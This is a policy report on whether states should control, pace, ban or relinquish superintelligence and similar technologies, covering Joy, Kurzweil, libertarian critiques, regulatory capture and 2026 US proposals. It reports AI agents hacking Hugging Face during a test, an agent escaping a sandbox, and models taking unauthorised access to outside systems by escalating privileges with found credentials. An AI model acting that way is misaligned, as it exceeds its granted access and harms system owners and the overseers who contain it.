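# State Control and Delay of Transformative Technologies such as Superintelligence

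## What it means for a state to control or delay a technology

Governments have long limited dangerous inventions by requiring tests of medicines before they are sold, inspecting nuclear plants and banning biological weapons by treaty. A technology that could transform or end everyone's life is a harder case. Some people want governments to slow, ban or take over such a technology while it is still being developed. Others think governments have no right to do so, or could not succeed. Part of the dispute dates to 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up certain lines of research. Today the dispute is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

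### Transformative technology and superintelligence

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change society about as much as industrialisation did, for good or ill. The definition rests on expectation because the question of whether to control or delay a technology comes up before anyone can observe its effects. Nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the atomic scale) have each been candidates at some point.

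Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) think it would bring cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth perhaps several orders of magnitude faster than today's. Early versions might quickly build better ones, which would build better ones in turn, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. The machines might also find a weapon that is cheap to make and able to destroy humanity. Bostrom and his co-authors assume all this rather than argue for it, and ask what good policy would look like if it held.

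People disagree about whether superintelligence is coming. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that it "is arriving". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there is no risk of its coming, and that the danger lies with the people who control the software. Common Dreams reported both remarks.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. In American official documents the phrase can therefore mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot. This report uses "superintelligence" in its older, narrower sense.

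### Why 2026 made the matter urgent

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents, systems that pursue long tasks on their own using software tools, could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then halted part of its training for two weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

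That month Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a slower pace across the industry. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused, citing the contest with China. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September.

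On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to pass a law. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers adopt shared limits on superintelligence.

Neither call has yet produced a binding rule. On 3 December the White House announced dates for the accord. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats take over Congress in January with several bills but no consensus on what a final law should contain.

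### Who decides, and when it arrives

Control concerns who decides what developers may build and on what terms, whether that is a government, a company, a group of companies or nobody in particular. Delay concerns whether the technology arrives later than it otherwise would have. A policy can change one without changing the other, but people who argue about these events often treat them as the same question.

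The American atomic bomb shows that a state can control a technology without delaying it. The US Army took charge of the project in 1942 and tested a weapon in July 1945. The state decided nearly everything, including who could work on the bomb and who could know of it, and used that power to go faster. Current American policy is partly similar. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump set up a federal Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts so that America stays in the lead. His executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, had already made it US policy to promote AI innovation and security. More government involvement in AI may therefore not slow it down, even if some people want it for that reason.

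Delay can also happen without the state, as it did at several AI companies in 2026. The clearest example is Anthropic, which put off the pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text) of its next model by at least six weeks. No law required the delay and no accident prompted it. In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei calls the delay proactive and says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

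If rivals carry on, such a pause can delay the technology by less than it delays the company. Suppose the leading developer is *L* months ahead of the next one and stops for *P* months, while the rival continues at the same speed. The next level of capability is then delayed by *P* or *L* months, whichever is shorter, because the rival reaches it after *L* months anyway. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, a company that paused alone for a year would lose its lead and delay the technology by only a few months. This calculation leaves out the pause's influence on rivals. Amodei thinks there is some, and that careful companies attract talent and so push others to copy them, but he concedes that commercial competition pushes the other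 way.

Altman and Brockman address this problem in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say that OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. They propose two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold of capability. They want limits because even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match its makers', might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. They therefore think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

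A limit of this kind needs a measure. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the score is hard to compare between developers and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. As Constantin noticed, the essay does not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that did not, so it plans for delay in fair detail but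 leaves control almost unaddressed.

Amodei's proposal of the same day would slow down similar things, but according to Diario TI, OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement among developers, while Anthropic would leave it to the law. Some critics distrust the companies under either arrangement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked for it to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. This objection concerns who should run a delay, so a person can share it and still accept Amodei's case for slowing down.

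### From disclosure to state ownership

States have many ways to intervene, and it helps to rank them by how much freedom they take from the developer.

Requests fall below the bottom of the scale because developers may refuse them. The September accord belongs here, as does the June order's request that developers provide a month of access to advanced models before publication. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

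The weakest real obligation is a duty to disclose. The developer may build what it likes but has to tell the government or the public about it. One proposal now before Congress would make AI incident reporting mandatory. Disclosure takes a developer little time, and it mainly gives the government the information it would need for any stronger measure.

Licensing bars a developer from proceeding until an authority agrees. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require such approval before advanced models are released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would in effect make official what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that requests and licences differ less in practice than on paper. The length of the delay depends on the regulator. One that works quickly and applies clear tests might delay a developer by weeks, while one that never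 grants a licence has imposed a ban.

Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that work on safety can keep up. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, a government centre for AI standards could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. A cruder method is to make developers wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Even if training took no time, that wait would limit a chain of models, each building the next, to four to six new models a year, but it would not limit how much each one improved on the last.

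A moratorium, or pause, is a halt that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes a moratorium that would stop work on advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. The campaign group Irreplaceable, which models itself on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, wants to halt all development of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Its director told AP that this would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good law.

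A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill also contains a ban, on superintelligence itself. A moratorium with an end date expires if nobody acts, while a ban lasts until legislators repeal it. A moratorium that ends only on conditions nobody knows how to meet falls between the two, and its opponents can fairly call it a ban. The effect of a prohibition depends on its breadth as well as its duration. For example, a company with no superintelligence to sell might lose less this year from a permanent ban on superintelligence than from six months without any new frontier model.

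The most complete form of control is state ownership of the technology. The United States did this with atomic energy in 1946, when Congress gave a new government commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Private companies could not own such material until the 1960s. State ownership does not necessarily mean delay, since the state can either shut a programme down or fund it heavily.

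The ranking leaves out the stage at which a measure takes effect, which matters a good deal for AI. A government can step in before training, before a company uses a model internally, or only before public release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test run by their own developer, and a licence that applied only to public release would not have covered that test. The draft SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with government evaluators testing models before a company deployed them even internally.

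### The questions in dispute

Whether delay is worthwhile depends partly on whose benefit counts. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish between two things people may want from progress, that humanity eventually reaches its full potential and that it does so soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of the results. If superintelligence led to cures for ageing, a delay of a few decades would mean that many people now alive missed them. But more time for safety work might reduce the risk of extinction, which they treat as plausibly "not very small".

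People also disagree about whether a delay is feasible. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, replies that China too is concerned about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), and that it is too early to give up on international policy. The two disagree more about feasibility than about danger, so changing their minds would require evidence about how earlier attempts at restraint went and whether states can check on each other.

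Even if a delay is worthwhile and possible, someone has to enforce it. This could be the developers themselves, a national regulator, or several governments acting together, and each has different interests and very different means of enforcement. Bostrom and his co-authors write that containing a truly dangerous technology might require either central control of it or monitoring good enough to catch any attempt at destructive use in time. A government with that much power over AI developers could also use it for many other purposes.

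## Relinquishment: choosing not to develop a dangerous technology

Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge it needs, because people judge it too dangerous. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for it in Wired magazine in April 2000. His worry began in 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil later wrote one of the main replies to Joy.

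### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because he thought they shared one danger. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. All three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, while a self-copying organism or machine can spread far from where someone released it.
2. Making such things will take knowledge more than rare materials or large plants. Nuclear weapons needed scarce raw materials and closely guarded information.
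3. Individuals, small groups or a laboratory accident could therefore do damage that once took a state's weapons programme.
4. Defences will come too late, or will be as dangerous as the thing they defend against. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed an immune system of tiny machines to protect the biosphere. Joy answered that it might attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body.
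5. If the unlimited pursuit of knowledge puts everyone in clear danger of extinction, people should limit it, however much they value open inquiry.

He concluded that the only realistic course was to hold back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy argues by elimination, rejecting shields and escape into space before he arrives at relinquishment. But he judges shields more harshly than his own proposal. He dismisses them as undesirable, unachievable or both, yet calls policing relinquishment a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable" one. A reader could accept the first four steps and still think that relinquishment fails for the same reason as shields.

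The argument fits robots less well than it fits germs. Joy thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and would soon make improved copies of themselves. He also took seriously a comparison by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace humans much as North American mammals displaced South American marsupials. This could happen through competition alone, without a terrorist or an accident. This part of the essay is the closest to today's worry about superintelligence.

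### How he thought it would be policed

Joy was encouraged by the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and by the treaties that followed. He wanted similar inspections "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He expected this to be harder than nuclear inspection. Nuclear tests can be detected by their radioactivity, and in 1945 military work was fairly easy to separate from civilian work. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit and would not want to show inspectors their secrets. Joy therefore suggested new protections for intellectual property, so that firms could allow inspections without losing what they owned. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

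Joy did not settle who would decide which knowledge was forbidden or what would happen to someone who pursued it anyway. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* doubted that the inspections were practical, though its writer liked the idea about intellectual property.

By 2006 Joy was recommending different tools. In an interview summarised in KurzweilAI's *How much do we need to know?* (2006), he said, "Rather than regulate things, we could price catastrophe into the cost of doing business." Companies doing research that their peers considered risky would have to insure against disaster, which would make the most dangerous projects too expensive to continue. Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research* reports that Joy also wanted guilds of scientists with authority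 to limit access to dangerous ideas.

Insurance works better for large accidents than for ones humanity could not recover from. An insurer cannot lose more than its total assets, so it has no commercial reason to charge extra for damage beyond that amount. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody would be left to file a claim. A government could set the premium itself, but that would still be regulation.

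### Moratoriums, arms control and Luddism

Joy's proposal is closer to a ban than to a moratorium because he set no date or condition for lifting his restrictions. Most bans forbid a product or an activity, but he wanted to stop some of the research that comes before it. Arms control usually limits weapons that states already have or are trying to build, while Joy wanted to act earlier and mostly on companies. Relinquishment and arms control overlap, since he counted the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as relinquishment and hoped they would start a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies.

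Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* recalls that critics also called Bill Joy a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The charge is weak, because Joy wrote that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably. He also thought that golden rice, modified to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed with care. His main fear about genetic engineering was a deliberate or accidental plague.

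### Kurzweil's narrower version

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the danger. He often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, and he expected that routine biology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he rejected giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology.

His first reason was that the research helped people. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research had stopped because somebody might misuse it. He also thought a broad halt was impossible, because nanotechnology results from a trend toward smaller parts across all technology, with countless separate projects, and any country or company that dropped out would commit "economic suicide". If governments banned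 the field anyway, work would continue underground, and only the least responsible people would have the deadliest skills.

The benefits of biotechnology are a strong argument against banning it, but Joy had not clearly asked for a ban. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies, and his remarks on golden rice suggest he would have kept much of genetic engineering. Kurzweil's argument that a ban would drive work underground relies on Joy's own premise that small groups can do the work cheaply. Kurzweil may be right that secret work would escape ethics and regulation, but a ban could still slow it, because people working in secret have a harder time finding money, colleagues and equipment.

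Kurzweil did support what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only the most dangerous uses or designs within a field while the rest continues. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. A related rule would forbid machines that carry their own instructions for copying. In a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the Broadcast Architecture, a machine would get those instructions from a secure central server, so one that escaped and lost contact with the server could not multiply. Living cells carry their instructions as DNA, so biology has no such safeguard, although Kurzweil thought nanotechnology might eventually supply one.

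This is a sensible safety rule that requires giving up very little, but it restrains only those who follow it. Kurzweil therefore added regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance, which bring much of the loss of privacy that Joy expected. Fine-grained relinquishment can also be harder to verify than the broad kind because, as Joy had observed, checking becomes harder the more the forbidden work resembles the permitted work. An inspector can tell fairly easily whether a country has a nanotechnology industry at all, but it is much harder to tell whether one machine among thousands of legal ones carries its own copying instructions.

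Relinquishment also requires someone to decide what is too dangerous to develop or publish, and experts disagree about this. In October 2005 scientists published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed more than 50 million people. Ray Kurzweil demanded that it be taken off the web, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’*. Joy similarly said that people should not be able to "just get the code to the plague or the flu". But the US government's biosecurity advisers had unanimously endorsed publication, as CIDRAP's *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* reports.

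American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012) defends the advisers by arguing that rebuilding the virus from its sequence would take considerable expertise, that people today have some immunity to related strains, and that scientists gossip so much that secrecy could slow the spread of a result but hardly contain it. It also reports that in December 2011 the advisers wanted critical details left out of two papers on a bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, but had changed their minds by March 2012. I doubt a rule that depends on such judgements would be applied consistently, and a mistaken decision to publish cannot be reversed.

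### The comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that society can live with things that copy themselves. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through, but antivirus software and other defences kept up. He put the damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers, though he did not show how he got the figure. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that this helps his case because people write them more freely and defend against them more casually than they would if lives were at stake.

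He is probably right that a deadlier threat would get a stronger response. But engineers build antivirus defences by learning from infections. A virus spreads, someone captures a copy, and engineers send out a fix, while the owners of ruined machines restore their files. This works only if the first victims are few enough that everyone else can learn from them.

Defences must be far more reliable when a single failure is final. If they stop 99.9 per cent of dangerous releases, that would be an excellent record against ordinary computer viruses. But over 1,000 independent releases, the chance that none gets through is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent would mean stopping all but about one release in 100,000. A more vigorous response could reduce both the number of releases and the share that gets through, and smaller accidents would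 give defenders some practice. Even so, low average losses from past failures are poor evidence about a failure that nobody would survive.

### Society as the brake

Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Brown and Duguid, in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), were more sympathetic and did not think him a Luddite, but they accused him of tunnel vision for projecting each technology forward as if nobody would react to it along the way. They argued that technology and society shape each other, and that he overlooked how institutions such as courts, regulators and protest movements slow technologies down.

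Nuclear power and genetically modified food are good examples of technologies that did not advance as expected. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protesters, consumers and regulators turned against it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn contaminated other crops.

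Brown and Duguid also questioned how dangerous self-copying technologies would be. They argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, and that early artificial replicators would be fragile and need carefully controlled conditions, so people could stop them by changing those conditions. Their argument has held up well for nanotechnology. Joy thought machines able to assemble almost anything from molecules were quite likely within 20 years, but they have not arrived.

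Their doubts about AI have not held up well. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor until machines could, for example, reach an agreement among themselves. Hundreds of AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, which makes that test less reassuring. The surroundings such agents depend on are the world's networked computers, which people have spent decades making reliable and would find very costly to switch off.

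The larger weakness of Brown and Duguid's reply is that institutions may respond too slowly. Opposition to modified crops grew over years, while the crops did limited harm. Something that doubled every day would grow about a billionfold in 30 days, before many legislatures could hold a hearing. Institutions also responded late in Brown and Duguid's own historical examples. The American reforms of the early twentieth century followed decades of upheaval, and the agencies that governed atomic energy came after Hiroshima. People could recover from those delays. The reply therefore works best where harm builds slowly or gives a clear warning, and much less well where people might not recover from the first serious accident.

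Brown and Duguid's argument is also more compatible with relinquishment than it first appears. They criticised Joy for relying on scientists of good conscience to refuse dangerous work, but he had also asked for inspections and treaties. They wanted new institutions and wrote that delay and caution are "not necessarily bad". A public decision not to build something could be one of the social responses they had in mind. They also granted that warnings like Joy's help to prevent the disasters they predict.

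### From fields of knowledge to one kind of system

Proposals to relinquish superintelligence are usually narrower than Joy's. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. *Godfathers-of-AI-Warn-Superintelligence-Could-Trigger-Human-Extinction* (Gucia, 2026) reported that more than 2,000 people had signed. One signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said he still wanted AI tools to help cure diseases. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban, "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But it is a moratorium by the usual definition,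 even if nobody knows when scientists will agree.

Other proposals differ in how much AI development they would restrict. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a global ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans, according to the listing for *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026). An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) goes further, asking for an international ban on developing any more powerful AI systems. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Rodriguez and Cox describe, is less restrictive. In it, the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but superintelligence still arrives in 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) calls this a "verified slowdown",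 and it is closer to pacing than to relinquishment.

Joy's argument also changes when the target is advanced AI. He feared technologies that small groups could build without large facilities, but training a leading AI model now takes data centres that few organisations can afford. While that remains true, inspectors can look for those data centres. The case for prohibition also no longer depends on a malicious user. It can rest on Moravec's worry about a superior competitor, or on the risk of a system that its makers cannot control.

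A ban on superintelligence alone resembles the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil favoured, but its target is harder to identify in advance than the one in his nanotechnology example. An engineer knows whether a nanomachine carries its own copying instructions, because the engineer put them there. Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, and developers may not know that until they have trained it. A ban therefore has to stop them some distance before the threshold for superintelligence, and the less certain they are about where that threshold is, the more ordinary AI research the ban has to cover.

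In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he did not sign an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. He called the criterion too vague and warned that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He wanted a "more tailored" approach that would let work on medicine and energy continue, but did not say what it would forbid.

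## Libertarian objections to relinquishment

Kurzweil thought Joy wanted to give up too much, but libertarians tend to deny that a government may make anyone give up research at all. They hold that people may do as they like with themselves and their property as long as they respect the same freedom in others, and that a state may use force only to protect that freedom. Some believe this because they think people have natural rights, others because they think free societies do better. The two groups usually agree about policy, but they can disagree when a risk falls on everyone.

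### Max More's reply to Joy

The philosopher Max More led the Extropy Institute, a group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. In May 2000 he answered Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, calling relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He gave a third objection, that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but left that argument for another text. More later proposed a "proactionary principle", under which people who want to restrict a technology have to justify the restriction.

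Joy had hoped that humanity could agree to hold back. More replied that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. States had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though the weapons are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. Safe designs such as Merkle's would reduce accidents only among people willing to use them. If only responsible people held back, they would be disarming themselves. More concluded that open societies should speed up, because only the most advanced knowledge could protect them from attacks and accidents elsewhere.

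This makes good sense for a technology that can be used to defend against itself. A country that understands engineered germs, for example, is better placed to make vaccines against them. It makes less sense for superintelligence, because the responsible developer's own system may be the danger, and a developer who hurries to stay ahead has less time to make it safe. More accepted that runaway AI was a real problem. He proposed that people integrate each advance in computing into their own bodies and organisations, so that humans and machines would never become rivals. Since then, AI models have improved far faster than the implants this would require.

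More's ethical argument compares Joy with Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and could win them an infinite reward. Relinquishment is similarly worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the reduction in the chance of extinction, *L* is the loss from extinction, and *C* is the loss from relinquishment itself. More thought Joy had assumed a large *p* and a small *C*. More himself put *p* at practically zero for a global agreement and below zero for a partial one, which would leave the most dangerous people in the lead. He thought *C* was enormous because billions of sick people would go on suffering from diseases that the forbidden research might have cured.

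In libertarian terms, the sick person's complaint is fairly modest, because the sick person asks only that the state not stop people from making a cure, not that anyone supply one. But because *L* is so large, even a small positive *p* could outweigh very great harm, so More's ethical argument depends heavily on his claim that relinquishment cannot work.

Max More also argued, citing Nietzsche, that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be right for someone who values knowledge and progress above safety. A libertarian has a good reason to reject this argument, because More may risk his own life for knowledge but not other people's.

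### Freedom of inquiry

More accused Joy of joining "the centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who attacked the pursuit of knowledge, and said that Joy should have been open about their methods, such as burning books and putting science under state control. The libertarian argument behind this complaint has two premises:

1. The state may use force only against people who violate someone's rights or threaten to.
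2. Studying a subject, writing code and publishing results violate nobody's rights.

It follows that the state may not forbid research merely because somebody might misuse the results. Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who wrote the best-known modern defence of a minimal state, later doubted libertarianism but returned to something close to the first premise near the end of his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he wrote in a late book that a society should use coercion only to make people respect others' negative rights, which are rights against interference.

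The second premise is much more convincing for a theorem than for an AI agent. Developers learn what a model can do by running it, and a running agent can act on other people's property. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security evaluations. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Under ordinary libertarian principles that is trespass, and the company that ran the agent should answer for it.

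The liberty argument is therefore a fair criticism of Joy, who wanted to limit knowledge itself, but it is weaker against proposals that limit only the training of very large models. Those proposals would still restrict people who have not yet hurt anyone, so a libertarian who accepts them needs to explain when a risk is serious enough to justify force.

### Dispersed knowledge and trial and error

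Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could run an economy well, because the relevant knowledge is spread across millions of people and much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances. Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought that people become safer mainly by trying things, noticing mistakes and correcting them, and that a society that demands proof of safety in advance loses chances to learn this way. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) turned these ideas into a policy under which innovators would be free to experiment by default and governments would deal with most problems after they appear.

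Applied to relinquishment, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows in advance which lines of research will prove useful or which will prove dangerous.
2. A regulator knows even less than the people doing the work.
3. People discover both benefits and dangers by experiment.
4. A regulator who forbids experiments will therefore block valuable work by mistake, and will also prevent people from learning how to make the technology safe.

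The history of AI gives some support to the first two steps. Few people in 2010 could have predicted which methods would produce today's models, so a law passed that year against dangerous AI research would probably have restricted the wrong research.

The usual reply, which also applies to Kurzweil's computer viruses, is that trial and error works only when people can survive the errors. Markets can tolerate many failures because everyone can copy the one good design among a hundred bad ones. If one failure could kill everyone, the outcome depends on the worst experiment instead of the best, and more experimenters increase the risk. Competition also gives a company a reason to avoid only the losses it would bear itself. A company that builds a bad product may go bankrupt, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would also harm people outside the company that built it.

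Thierer accepted part of this, allowing some precaution where harm would be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Superintelligence could easily cause irreversible and catastrophic harm, but the harm might not look immediate until it was too late to prevent. How much a libertarian concedes depends on whether smaller accidents will come first. So far they have. OpenAI's agents caused a survivable incident, outsiders studied it, and the company changed its practice. Wildavsky thought safety improves through this kind of learning. But that is a reason to keep experiments small and contained, which someone may have to enforce, and it does not guarantee that the next error will also be small.

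If regulators cannot predict what a new model will do, its developers often cannot either. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason not to let officials choose which AI products succeed, but a weaker reason to let anyone run an experiment whose worst result nobody can predict.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in 1971, when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

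The argument has two premises. The first is that rules impose fixed costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. If every developer needed a $10 million audit, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the audit, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The second is that regulators depend on large companies for expertise, and often for staff. Large companies therefore have both a reason to ask for rules and the means to shape them.

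Critics made this charge against Amodei well before his proposals of autumn 2026. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, became the most persistent critic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces his version of the charge to a podcast in May 2025, in which he said he suspected Anthropic of having an "agenda" behind its warnings. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was calling a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

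In his September essay, Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down together and the government to help them talk, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. According to Townhall, Sacks called this a cartel and "another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall considers the request for government help the best evidence for his case, but companies planning an honest safety agreement would need the same help, so the request is weak evidence of motive. Critics also disagree about the motive. Karpf thinks Anthropic was winning when it asked for rules, while a post quoted by Hot Air (2026) claims that Anthropic wants its rivals to wait until it catches up.

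One dispute is over a compute threshold, and its figures can be checked. A draft bill written by Anthropic, which leaked in October, classed a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. On 30 November Sacks said that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A rebuttal that Hot Air reprints adds that California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies too.

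Amodei denies that Anthropic intends to harm smaller companies. In his November essay, as quoted by Hot Air, he writes that "This has never been our intent" and that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. He had earlier pointed to SB 53, a California law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the leaked text translated the company's published ideas into legislative language, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate.

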